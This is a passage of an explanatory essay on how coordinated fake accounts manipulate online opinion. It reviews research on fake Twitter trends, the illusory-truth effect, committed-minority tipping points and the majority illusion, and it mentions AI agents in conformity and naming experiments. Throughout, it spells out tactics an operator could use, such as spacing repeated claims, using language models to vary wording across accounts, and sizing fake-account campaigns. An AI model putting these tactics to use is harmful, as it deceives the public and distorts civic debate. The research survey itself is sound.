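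Many of the accounts belonged to real people. In a sample of 1,031, almost half had recent, original posts and ordinary conversations, and the researchers suspect that most of these had been hacked. Some opposition supporters had unknowingly posted slogans praising President Erdoğan. The researchers spoke to 13 owners, who either didn't know about the posts or didn't think they were a big enough problem to deal with. The business also seems to have served anyone who paid. One group of accounts promoted 80 trends for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, and betting websites were among the biggest customers.

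None of this took skill with language. The fake posts were random dictionary words around the chosen phrase, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and likes contain no words. Language models may therefore add less to vote manipulation than to fake conversation, where each account has to sound like a different person. They could help most by giving an account a believable history between votes, so that the platform is slower to remove it.

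Operators can already buy votes, as the NATO centre's purchases on seven platforms in 2025 showed. Automated accounts can also supply other signals of approval. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used two accounts, one that looked human and one with "bot" in its name, to give visible awards to Reddit posts and comments. They chose contributions by fairly inexperienced users and gave the awards before other people had voted or commented, because they expected early awards to have more impact.

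### How long does a false lead last?

The direct effect of fake votes on a ranking fades quickly as real votes arrive. Once a post has 100 real votes, removing five fake ones would hardly change its position, which depends mostly on the real votes it gained while the fake ones made it more visible.

How far Twitter's fake trends spread depended largely on the public. They stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten, although further attacks or open campaigning helped some of them. Yet people mostly ignored the trends that were advertisements. When a betting site bought a trend, its own account was sometimes the only one to use the phrase afterwards. A slogan for an opposition candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election also got onto the list through fake posts, but it spread widely after well-known users took it up.

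Quality can correct a false lead in a similar way. In the music market with the inverted counts, the very best songs eventually regained their popularity, but most other songs kept their false rankings. Quality in these experiments, however, means how many people choose something when they can't see what others chose. By that standard, a false story about overcharging may well be of higher quality than a dull, accurate one, and honest votes would then help keep the false story at the top.

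People may be harder to mislead when they can check for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016), which reports experiments with likes on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that herding affects ratings less when customers can learn about quality elsewhere. Film reviews are easy to look up, but few residents can test a water meter, so the number of likes on a complaint about one may be some of the best evidence they have.

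Other voters are the remaining safeguard, but they seem to protect against fake down-votes better than fake up-votes. Readers of the news site corrected only the fake down-votes. Encouragement can make voters more critical, though. Nieman Lab (2017) reports an experiment on r/worldnews in which pinned comments asked readers to fact-check tabloid stories. Those stories ended up with about half the score of tabloid stories without such a comment. When the comment also encouraged readers to vote down unreliable stories, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

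A false signal can also mislead people after it has left the page if they treat it as a record of what the public thought. In September 2018, fake posts pushed a Turkish hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Twitter's trending list, where it caused a real and mostly hostile reaction. Elmas and colleagues found several academic studies that later attributed the hashtag to the Turkish public, including one that explained it as a response from social media users who feared a new wave of migration.

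## Does repeating a claim make people believe it?

The forty comments about the water meters could affect Paul even if nobody liked them and he never noticed how many people were writing. By the end of the month he has read the same claim forty times, and people tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen it before, which is called the **illusory-truth effect**. One persistent account can produce this effect, so it isn't obvious what an operator gains by using hundreds.

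Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, were plausible but not things most students would know. People did this three times, at two-week intervals. Some statements were repeated each time, and people became more inclined to call these true, whether or not they were. Ratings of the statements that weren't repeated stayed the same.

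### Why does a familiar statement seem true?

The most common explanation is **processing fluency**, the ease with which someone takes in information. Reading a statement once makes it easier to read again. People notice the ease but not its cause, and they take the ease as a sign that the statement is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites two findings that support this explanation without involving repetition. People rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read, and when the speaker is easy to understand.

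It can be reasonable to judge a claim by how easy it is to process. A reviewer of a recent meta-analysis points out in the published *Peer Review File* that claims are easier to process when they are coherent, fit what someone already knows, or have wide support, as well as when they are repeated. People go wrong because they can't tell which of these made a claim feel easy. That may also be why the students in Weaver and colleagues' experiments thought an opinion was more popular after one person had repeated it.

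A newer account, the **referential theory**, tries to explain where the ease comes from. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, illustrate it with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most people already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest". Reading the statement creates that link in memory and rereading it strengthens it, so the parts of the statement seem to belong together. The theory implies that repeating the same words with an incompatible meaning won't have this effect. Paul's forty comments all link the new meters to high bills, so they should reinforce one another even though each is worded differently.

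These explanations are compatible, and each may cover only part of the effect. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses both people's answers and how quickly they give them. It attributes the effect to a mixture of easier reading, a bias towards responding "true", and faster accumulation of evidence that the statement is true. The bias makes it harder to treat a truth rating as a belief, because some people may only be readier to press "true" when a statement looks familiar.

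### How large is the effect?

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimate that one earlier exposure to a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. As a rough illustration, suppose people would accept 50 out of 100 unfamiliar statements. If their ratings follow a bell curve, this shift would lead them to accept about 64. The last column of this table makes the same conversion for different kinds of study.

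| Studies | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) | Statements accepted out of 100, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 64 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 68 |
| People judged whether the statements were true at first | 0.10 | 54 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 66 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 57 |
| Something indicated at first that the statement was false | −0.18 | 43 |

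The rows may also differ for other reasons, since researchers who study headlines often use different methods from those who study trivia. But the gap between headlines and ordinary statements remained when Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. They suggest this is because headline studies often used less ambiguous items, or because the look of a social media post makes people wary.

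The overall figure already includes a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, which was needed because small studies with weak or negative results seem to be missing from the literature. Ye and colleagues also estimated many statistics that the original papers left out, and the result ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the assumptions used. The effect seems very unlikely to disappear altogether.

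The size of the effect outside the laboratory is harder to estimate. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, examined 181 studies, all from Western universities. Most of the studies repeated trivia statements word for word in a single session, with very little delay. In nearly all such experiments, people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements, which makes the familiar ones stand out. Ye and colleagues found only five results from studies where one group judged repeated statements and another judged new ones. The average effect size was 0.17, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect. If repeated claims gain belief mainly because they are easier to process than the new claims around them, a claim that appears every day in a feed full of other familiar claims may gain less than claims did in the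 laboratory.

### Does it help to know better?

Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised truth ratings both for statements that people had the knowledge to judge and for statements that they did not. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could only affect people who didn't know the answer. On that assumption, repeating that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth shouldn't persuade someone who knows that it's the Pacific.

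They explained the result with a model in which people consult their feeling of ease first and their knowledge only if that feeling doesn't settle the matter. The alternative is that people search their knowledge first. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease decides the answer, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the two models give:

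knowledge first: chance of answering "true" = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: chance of answering "true" = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose someone can retrieve the right answer 90% of the time and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. When the claim doesn't feel easy to process (F = 0), both models predict that they will accept a falsehood 5% of the time. If repetition raises F to 0.2, the first model predicts 6% and the second predicts 24%. Knowledge therefore gives almost complete protection against repetition in the first model, but little in the second.

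Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the ease-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that they tested the other model unfairly, by assuming that people find it as easy to reject a falsehood as to confirm a truth. Without that assumption, the other model fitted the existing data about as well as the ease-first model, and it did better in two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish the two. The disagreement is unresolved, but "knowledge does not protect" now looks too strong as a general rule.

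Paul has never tested a water meter and has no knowledge to retrieve, so K is zero and the two models' formulas become identical. If F rises from 0 to 0.2, his chance of accepting the claim rises from 50% to 60%. An operator who wants to exploit repetition would therefore do better with claims that people can't easily check against what they know, which often include local complaints and rumours.

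Political loyalty doesn't seem to protect people reliably from this effect either. According to Hassan and Barber's summary of Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), people believed false headlines from the 2016 US presidential election more after seeing them before, even when the headlines conflicted with their politics and carried a label that cast doubt on them. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for people who accept climate science. Repetition may not increase belief in claims as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square", but studies have produced conflicting results.

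Some people are consistently more susceptible to repetition than others. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 truth judgements from 543 people in five sessions over 33 days, and found substantial individual differences that behaved like a stable trait. An average effect of 0.37 may therefore hide a group of people who respond much more strongly to repetition, and an operator that could identify them could target them.

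### How much do further repetitions add?

Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement more than once before the test, so we can't use their estimate to predict the effect of forty comments. Hassan and Barber tested much heavier repetition. In their second experiment, 57 people saw obscure trivia statements in a session of more than an hour. Each statement appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times, and people rated how interesting it was each time. A week later, they rated how true these statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

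| Earlier showings | Average truth rating | Gain per extra showing since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.017 |

The first showing produced half of the total gain, and the first nine produced 93% of it. Differences after nine showings were too small to distinguish from chance. The curve was similar in the first experiment, which went up to nine showings, with the first showing producing 55% of the total gain.

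Hassan and Barber describe the relationship between repetition and perceived truth as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of exposure adds about the same amount. A logarithm fits better than a straight line, but the ratings in the second experiment flattened even faster than a logarithm would. Tripling the showings from 9 to 27 added just 0.09 points. Hassan and Barber mention that Donald Trump said 86 times that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun, and they infer that each repetition made the claim seem slightly truer. Judging by their own figures, though, the later repetitions probably mattered mostly because they reached voters who had missed the earlier ones.

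This experiment put all the repetition into one sitting, and every statement was true. A campaign can spread its repetitions over weeks. Hassan and Barber report preliminary results from their laboratory in which spaced repetitions worked better than repetitions close together. If that holds up, an operator gains more from spacing posts out than from posting more of them, and an account that mentions the meters once a week could do better than one that posts ten complaints in an afternoon.

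### Delays, warnings and checking

The effect can last more than a week without further repetition. In Ye and colleagues' data, it averaged 0.46 when people judged the statements immediately, 0.36 after a delay of two days to a week, and 0.25 after more than a week. This apparent decline was not statistically reliable after they accounted for other differences between the studies, but the experiments on response times did find that the effects of repetition faded as the delay grew. Paul may also feel surer of his judgement than he should, since Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that repetition makes people more confident in their answers whether or not the statements are true.

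General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference in the meta-analysis, whether they came before people first saw the statements or before the test. The paper's reviewer cites an experiment in which a warning did help, but only if it came before people first saw the statements. Many papers in the meta-analysis don't report whether participants were warned, so the pooled result isn't strong evidence against that finding.

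Specific information worked better. When people learned at the outset that a particular statement was false, repetition made them less likely to believe it. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition shrank greatly when people got feedback or had a reason to distrust the source, but found no reliable reduction from labels attached to the statement. They had only five results for labels, and the wording probably matters. In earlier work, an explicit "false" label eliminated the effect, while "disputed by third-party fact-checkers" did little to reduce it.

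Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it also cuts the effect sharply, from about 0.4 to 0.1. Even thinking about whether to share a headline may help. Pennycook and colleagues asked people about sharing when they first saw the headlines, and found a smaller effect than a study that asked how funny the headlines were. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* suggests that people use some of the same cues to decide what to share and what to believe. The benefit of judging truth first seems to wear off after about two days, according to Ye and colleagues. Someone who questions the first complaint about the meters may have lost that protection by the time the story reaches the local paper.

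### Does repetition change attitudes too?

Paul could come to believe that the meters overcharge people without wanting the city to remove them. He might think the old meters were worse, or that a refund would be enough. The illusory-truth effect concerns whether people believe a claim, and most experiments on it don't test whether they also come to want something done about it. The meta-analysis excluded studies that asked people whether they agreed with a statement instead of whether it was true.

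Even the first step is somewhat doubtful, because a higher truth rating could come from the bias towards answering "true" rather than from belief. A real belief should affect other judgements, so someone who now believes that the meters run fast should also expect a higher bill next month. *Illusory implications* addresses this problem and concludes that incidental exposure to an idea can create beliefs.

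Repetition has a less dependable effect on opinions than on facts. Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 people, using facts, falsehoods and opinions such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". When people first sorted the statements by topic, repetition later raised the truth ratings of all three kinds. When they first decided whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, repetition no longer raised the ratings of opinions they had recognised as opinions, and it lowered the ratings of some kinds of opinion.

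Riesthuis and Woods also counted about 55 articles that cite a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues as proof that repetition works on social and political opinions. That study's relevant result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers did not test opinions separately. An operator would probably do better to disguise an opinion as a fact than to repeat it openly. For example, "The new meters have added £200 to my bill" may gain more from repetition than "The council should be ashamed of itself".

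Most of these experiments last a few minutes or a week, and they measure how true a sentence seems. Political scientists have tried to follow attitudes over time. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran three experiments with material from partisan American news outlets. In the first, people read an article from Fox News against legalising marijuana, one from MSNBC in favour of it, or one about grocery shopping. The Fox article made people more conservative on the issue by 0.14 on a standardised scale, and the difference was 0.22 two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect. (People in this comparison chose another article to read after the first week, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single one.)

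The other two experiments showed people a single round of material about breaking up large technology companies, then asked which of nine companies regulators should break up. Immediately after watching an MSNBC clip, people chose 0.49 more companies than people who had watched a clip about making a chicken sandwich. A week later the difference was 0.23. An MSNBC text had an effect of 0.17 at first and 0.24 after a week, while the effect of a Fox text fell to about zero.

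These results show that one article or clip can affect attitudes for at least a week, but not that it usually does. The last two experiments each compared two outlets on two measures, and only two of the eight results after a week were statistically significant. Both involved MSNBC and the number of companies. Many participants had dropped out by then, although Baum and colleagues found no sign that dropping out depended on what people had read or watched.

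The first experiment also tested **accumulation**, meaning whether two doses have more effect than one. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that they do, but their estimate was so imprecise that we can learn almost nothing from it. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from about minus five to plus six times the effect of one. Participants were split among nine combinations, with three kinds of article in each of two weeks, and no combination had more than 148 people.

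Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a proper test would need. If the second article adds as much as the first, which they consider optimistic, repeating the full design for the Fox material would take 33,083 people, and a version reduced to three groups would take 11,028. If the second article added only half as much, the three-group version would need about 44,000, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. They conclude that most researchers don't have the means to run such an experiment.

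Repeating political messages could therefore produce small gains that no one has measured. Some earlier studies that Baum and colleagues review found that a second exposure added less than the first, and others found that it added nothing. This resembles Hassan and Barber's flattening curve, but it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to political messages, because someone who reads a second article against marijuana may have spent the week hearing opposing arguments, which someone rereading a trivia statement does not face.

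### When repetition puts people off

Repetition can also make people less receptive. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis of advertising in which attitudes improved up to about ten exposures and then got worse. Their own participants showed no such decline after 27 exposures, but the experiment did not involve selling them anything.

The effect seems to depend on what people already thought of the source. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes a 2023 experiment in which 845 people read repeated messages about climate change. With repetition, people who distrusted scientific authority found the messages more tiring and harder to follow, and became less likely to support climate action. The messages became easier for those who trusted scientific authority, and their support grew. Repeating a message to everyone could therefore make a campaign's supporters more supportive and its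 opponents more opposed, and an average across both groups might show no change.

Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how often people saw advertisements about distracted driving over nearly two weeks. The advertisements made people think more about the subject but also provoked **reactance**, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. They did not change attitudes or make people more tired of the message than control messages did. Anger rose steadily with each exposure. Hardly anyone favours distracted driving, so there may have been little room for attitudes to improve, but the anger suggests that repeating even an uncontroversial message has a downside.

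### What do many accounts add?

The experiments by Weaver, O'Donnell and their colleagues suggest that extra speakers make a view seem more popular but do little to make a repeated factual claim more believable. So forty accounts could be better than one account posting forty times at persuading Paul that his neighbours are angry, but not much better at persuading him that the meters are faulty.

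Separate accounts may still help an operator avoid the suspicion that repetition provokes. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, who said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. According to the researchers' statistical model, repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the founder and, in turn, their belief in the claim. If seven apparent strangers had each made the claim once, none would have seemed insistent.

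The strangers would have to sound different from one another, since Lee and Lee's participants became suspicious when AI agents repeated each other. Changing the wording probably wouldn't weaken the effect much. Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases produced an effect at least as large as exact repetition, although they had only 16 results for paraphrases. Language models would be useful here because they can restate the same complaint in hundreds of ways. New accounts also have no record of past falsehoods, which helps an operator because distrust of a source can reverse the effect of repetition, at least when people remember where a claim came from.

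The largest benefit may be reach. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, showing a statement 27 times to one person raised their truth rating by 1.23 points. Showing it once to each of 27 people would have raised each rating by 0.62 points, or nearly 17 points in total. An operator with accounts in many local groups can spread a claim this way more easily than one who keeps posting in the same place. The calculation assumes that readers give the claim the same attention as the participants, who were paid to look at each statement for four seconds and then rate it. People scrolling past a comment may barely read it, and would then need some repetition to get the effect that a single showing had in the experiment.

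## How large a share of a group must coordinated accounts be?

An operator who posts once in each of many local groups may reach more people than one who concentrates on a single group. But some changes spread only where enough accounts push for them in the same group. Paul might mention the water meters to a friend after reading one complaint, but refuse to pay his bill only after several neighbours have refused.

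A person's **threshold** is the number or share of other people who must act before that person joins in. Mark Granovetter formalised the idea in a 1978 model that, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), explains how a small disturbance can set off a large cascade. Suppose ten residents are considering withholding payment. The first will do it whatever the others do, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up withholding payment.

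Now suppose the second resident also waits for two others to withhold payment. The first resident withholds payment and nobody follows, although only one person has become slightly more cautious. A single fake account that claimed to be withholding payment would restart the cascade and bring in all ten residents. If every resident instead waited for five others, it would take five fake accounts to bring in everyone, and four would have no effect.

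### One contact or several

News and diseases can spread through a single contact, which researchers call **simple contagion**. In **complex contagion**, people need contact with several others before they act. When one contact is enough, it makes sense for an operator to scatter accounts, because having two of them talk to the same people wastes effort. For complex contagion, several accounts have to reach the same person.

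*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) compared the two patterns in an online health community of 1,528 people. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and got an email whenever one of them registered for a new health forum. In half of the networks, many of a person's buddies were also one another's buddies. In the other half, Centola rewired the connections at random but kept each person's number of buddies the same.

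On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email had a smaller effect. Further emails made no significant difference, but few people received that many.

A second email was also a second reminder, so the experiment doesn't show whether people needed to hear from two buddies or just to hear the message twice. Registering for a free forum is a small step, and people would probably want to see more others doing the same before they stopped paying a bill.

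### Overturning a settled convention

A committed minority faces a harder task when everyone else already agrees. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each player and a random partner typed a name for the same photograph of a face. They earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' accounts all began typing a different one and never switched. Players couldn't tell these accounts from other players. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the accounts as computer bots, so the experiment tested a small coordinated campaign.

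In the five groups where these accounts made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the players were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single account, and only the larger one succeeded.

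The researchers explain the jump with a model in which people remember the last 12 names they heard and use the most common one. In a simplified version, everyone has 12 conversations before anyone reconsiders, and people toss a coin if the names are tied. If 21% of a large group always says the new name, about 1.5% of the others hear it often enough to switch. These converts then say it too, but the share of the others who have switched stalls at around 2%. If the committed share is 25%, about 3% of the others switch at first, which raises the total to 5% in the next step and 7% in the one after. It reaches 12% after eight steps and 99% after seventeen.

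*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) had earlier put the threshold at about 10%, using only equations and simulations. In its model, someone who hears a new opinion keeps both opinions in mind, and drops the old one if they hear the new one again before the old one, so two conversations can convert a person. Players in the naming experiment were evidently harder to convert, since minorities of well over 10% failed.

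Everything in this table comes from equations and simulations, not from data on people. The rows after the first come from Centola and colleagues' model, described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

| Assumption | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Two conversations can convert someone (Xie and colleagues) | About 10% |
| People follow the most common of the last 12 names they heard | 24.2% |
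| They remember only 4 names | More than 10% |
| They remember 100 names | 40% |
| They remember 12 names, but each person has only ten contacts | Slightly over 20% |
| They remember 12 names and like the new one twice as much | Under 10% |

The last row may matter most for real campaigns. If Paul's neighbours already dislike the water company, an operator would need far fewer accounts to turn them against the meters than to persuade them to accept a price rise.

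Other models widen the range. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) finds that the necessary share can approach 50% under some assumptions. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) models people talking in groups instead of pairs, and finds that a very small minority can succeed if people are reluctant to change their views. Perhaps the same reluctance stops people who are wavering from going back to the old view.

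### Silencing people instead of converting them

An operator may be able to change which opinions people express without changing anyone's mind. In 1974, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who sense disagreement around them keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which discourages more of them from speaking. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) explains that this **spiral of silence** can make a vocal minority look like the consensus while most people privately disagree.

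In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated a network in which people decide whether to speak by looking at what others express. When opinion was highly polarised, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely it was connected.

This figure is much lower than 25% partly because tipping a divided network, as the bots had to do, is easier than overturning an agreement, as the accounts in the naming experiment had to do. "Two out of three" may also be less impressive than it sounds, because if the two sides were evenly matched, each would win about half the time without any bots. No people took part in the simulation, so whether the result holds for real people depends on whether they fall silent as readily as the simulated ones.

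### How a small minority can look like a majority

The bots' position in the network matters because people judge what others think by the opinions they can see. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, the most central member of the network determined the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time.

Suppose ten residents discuss the meters online. Two well-connected residents think the meters are faulty, and the other eight don't. Each of the eight is in contact with both of them and with one other member of the eight. Two of their three contacts, or 67%, therefore hold a view that only 20% of the group holds. If people adopt a view once more than half of their contacts hold it, all eight will switch.

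Now suppose the two who hold this view are instead ordinary residents who are in contact with each other. The other six ordinary residents don't know anyone who holds it, and only two of each well-connected resident's eight contacts hold it. Nobody switches, although the view has as many supporters as before.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, call the first situation the **majority illusion**. They generated networks of 10,000 members, a few of whom had very many contacts, and gave 5% of the members a trait. When the best-connected members tended to have it, 60% to 80% of the network could see it in most of their contacts. The illusion was strongest when well-connected members were mainly in contact with poorly connected ones. In a real network of political blogs, a trait that 20% of the blogs had could look like the majority's trait to 60% or 70%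 of them. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives the example of a karate club where eight of the 34 members hold an unpopular belief. All but two of the other members would see it in at least half of their friends.

These figures show only what people in a network could see. The researchers assigned the traits themselves and did not ask anyone how common the traits seemed, so the figures don't show what people would conclude.

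The illusion is also hard to create from scratch, because new accounts usually have few followers. An operator would have to build up a following or take over established accounts, as the sellers of fake Turkish trends seem to have done. Two other models disagree somewhat on how much a following matters. In Lou, Flammini and Menczer's *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), getting into a critical fraction of the network matters more than producing content that grabs attention. Keijzer and Mäs argue in *The strength of weak bots* that bots can spread falsehoods even when they reach very few people directly.

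### When some members are AI agents

The accounts in the naming experiment followed a fixed rule, but a language model adapts to the people it talks to, so an AI agent might join a group's consensus instead of overturning it. Both outcomes seem to occur in Chen and colleagues' shape-describing game. They varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 and scored consensus by how similar in meaning the members' final descriptions were.

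| AI agents | People | Share of agents | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 |

With three agents, consensus was slightly stronger than among people alone, and the agents seemed to adopt the people's way of describing the shape. With eight or twelve agents, consensus was weaker. With eighteen, it recovered, but people had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape. The group with few agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with many used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People also agreed less with the final description when there were more agents. Nobody had told the agents to promote anything, but they ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start.

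These results don't establish the shares as thresholds. Judging by the numbers of participants, each row is a single group. The researchers' significance tests compare individuals, but members of a group influence one another, so the tests can't show how much two groups with the same share of agents would differ, and they might differ a lot. When the researchers used a smaller model at the same 33% share, the score was 0.73 instead of 0.53. They think the smaller model was too inconsistent to pull people in any direction, but with only one group per model, the difference could also be chance. People also had no prior opinion about the shape and little reason to defend their description.

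In another variation, the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording. Consensus became about 10% weaker, while the agents gained more influence over its content. Stubborn accounts may therefore be better at breaking up a group's agreement than at replacing it, which would suit an operator who only wants to cause confusion.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with only AI agents, in groups of 24 or 48. The committed share needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. One model's agents abandoned a name even when no agents were committed to an alternative. Groups developed strong preferences for particular names, sometimes when individual agents had shown none, and dislodging a favourite took far more committed agents.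 The threshold varied so much in this simple game that there is little reason to expect one figure to hold for all online discussions.

AI agents can also conform very strongly. Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Has the Final Say?*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two applicants for a pilot's job, then told it what others preferred. It switched in 99.9% of runs when eight colleagues disagreed and in 40% when one did. The choice was less clear-cut than Asch's line-judging task, so a direct comparison with his students would exaggerate the model's conformity.

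More recent models may still follow majorities. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), networks of AI agents tried to agree on red or blue. Half of the agents earned more from red and half from blue. In networks of 36, older open models agreed in 7.6% of games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 71%, though in a different mix of conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed more often because it gave up its preferred colour more readily and followed its neighbours' majority more closely.

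Agents that give in to the majority would work poorly as a committed minority, because Paul's neighbours could talk them out of their position unless the operator made them hold it. But if residents use their own AI agents to read the forum and advise them, the operator's fake majority might sway those agents more easily than it would sway the residents.

### From a group of 24 to a platform of millions

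A committed share counts the operator's accounts as part of the group. To make up a share s of a group with n real members, an operator therefore needs n × s ÷ (1 − s) accounts. This table applies three of the shares above to groups of different sizes.

| Real members | 4% (upper figure in Ross and colleagues' simulation) | 10% (Xie and colleagues' model) | 25% (Centola and colleagues' experiment) |
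|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 200 | 9 | 23 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 417 | 1,112 | 3,334 |
| 10 million | 417,000 | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |

An operator could plausibly run 67 accounts in a local forum, but running 3.3 million on one platform would be extremely difficult. Fewer accounts might be enough if influence depends on the share of messages people see rather than the share of accounts. Players in the naming game all spoke about equally often, but some online accounts can post far more than others. If 200 residents each post once a week, seven accounts that each post ten times a week supply 26% of the posts. Readers might notice the same seven names, but the experiments on repeated sources suggest that many wouldn't discount them enough. If only 20 of the 200 residents ever post, seven accounts could supply the same share by posting once a week each.

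In the models, a larger population makes little difference. Centola and colleagues' threshold stays at 24.2% as the population grows from 1,000 to 100,000. In Xie and colleagues' model, once a minority is above the threshold, the time to consensus grows with the logarithm of the population, so winning over 24 million people would take only about five times as long as winning over 24. These results assume that anyone can meet anyone, but most people on a platform see only a small part of it.

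Divisions between communities can contain a campaign. In Cabrera and colleagues' simulations, holders of one opinion were less likely to fall silent everywhere when the network consisted of many small communities with few links between them. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents that couldn't send messages never reached agreement in Jones and colleagues' most divided network. Centola's health forum did spread further in clustered networks, but probably because neighbouring circles overlapped, so people on the edge of one could hear from several buddies who had registered. In Jones and colleagues' most divided network, only a single link joined each cluster to the next, which isn't enough to persuade someone who follows the majority of their contacts. An operator might therefore take over one town's forum without affecting the next town's.

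Paul's incentives also differ from those of the players in the naming game, who earned money only by matching their partner and had no reason to care which name won. He gains nothing by agreeing with strangers about his meter, and he has a bill to check. Centola and colleagues accept that emotional attachment to a convention could increase resistance, although their model suggests that a slightly larger minority could still overcome it. Nobody in the game organised against the new name, whereas a water company can answer complaints and a moderator can remove accounts.

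Estimates from studies of real social change vary widely. Ashery and colleagues cite estimates of 30% to 40% for changing gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others suggesting that 0.3% of a population can be enough to change language or social norms. Centola and colleagues don't expect their own figure of 25% to apply everywhere. To find the figure for a particular forum, an operator would probably have to keep adding accounts until the discussion shifted.

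## Can coordinated accounts decide what a public talks about?

An operator can benefit even if nobody in Paul's town changes their mind about the water meters. If residents talk about the meters all summer, they talk less about other things, and the council may spend its next meeting on them instead of the bus contract.

Influencing which issues people think about, rather than their opinions on those issues, is called **agenda setting**. McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential election. In their 1972 paper, they argued that people learn how important an issue is from how much space the news gives it and where the story appears. They found that uncommitted voters in one community rated as most important the problems that their news media covered most.

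**Framing** is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. A story about the meters can stress faulty equipment, a greedy company or residents who waste water. Persuasion would get Paul to believe that the meters overcharge him, while agenda setting would only get him to think about meters rather than buses. The three overlap in practice. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the German tabloid Bild ran more and more stories about the former East Germany before the 1990 election. Nearly all of them were optimistic, and people who read Bild more tended to see the region's problems as less important.

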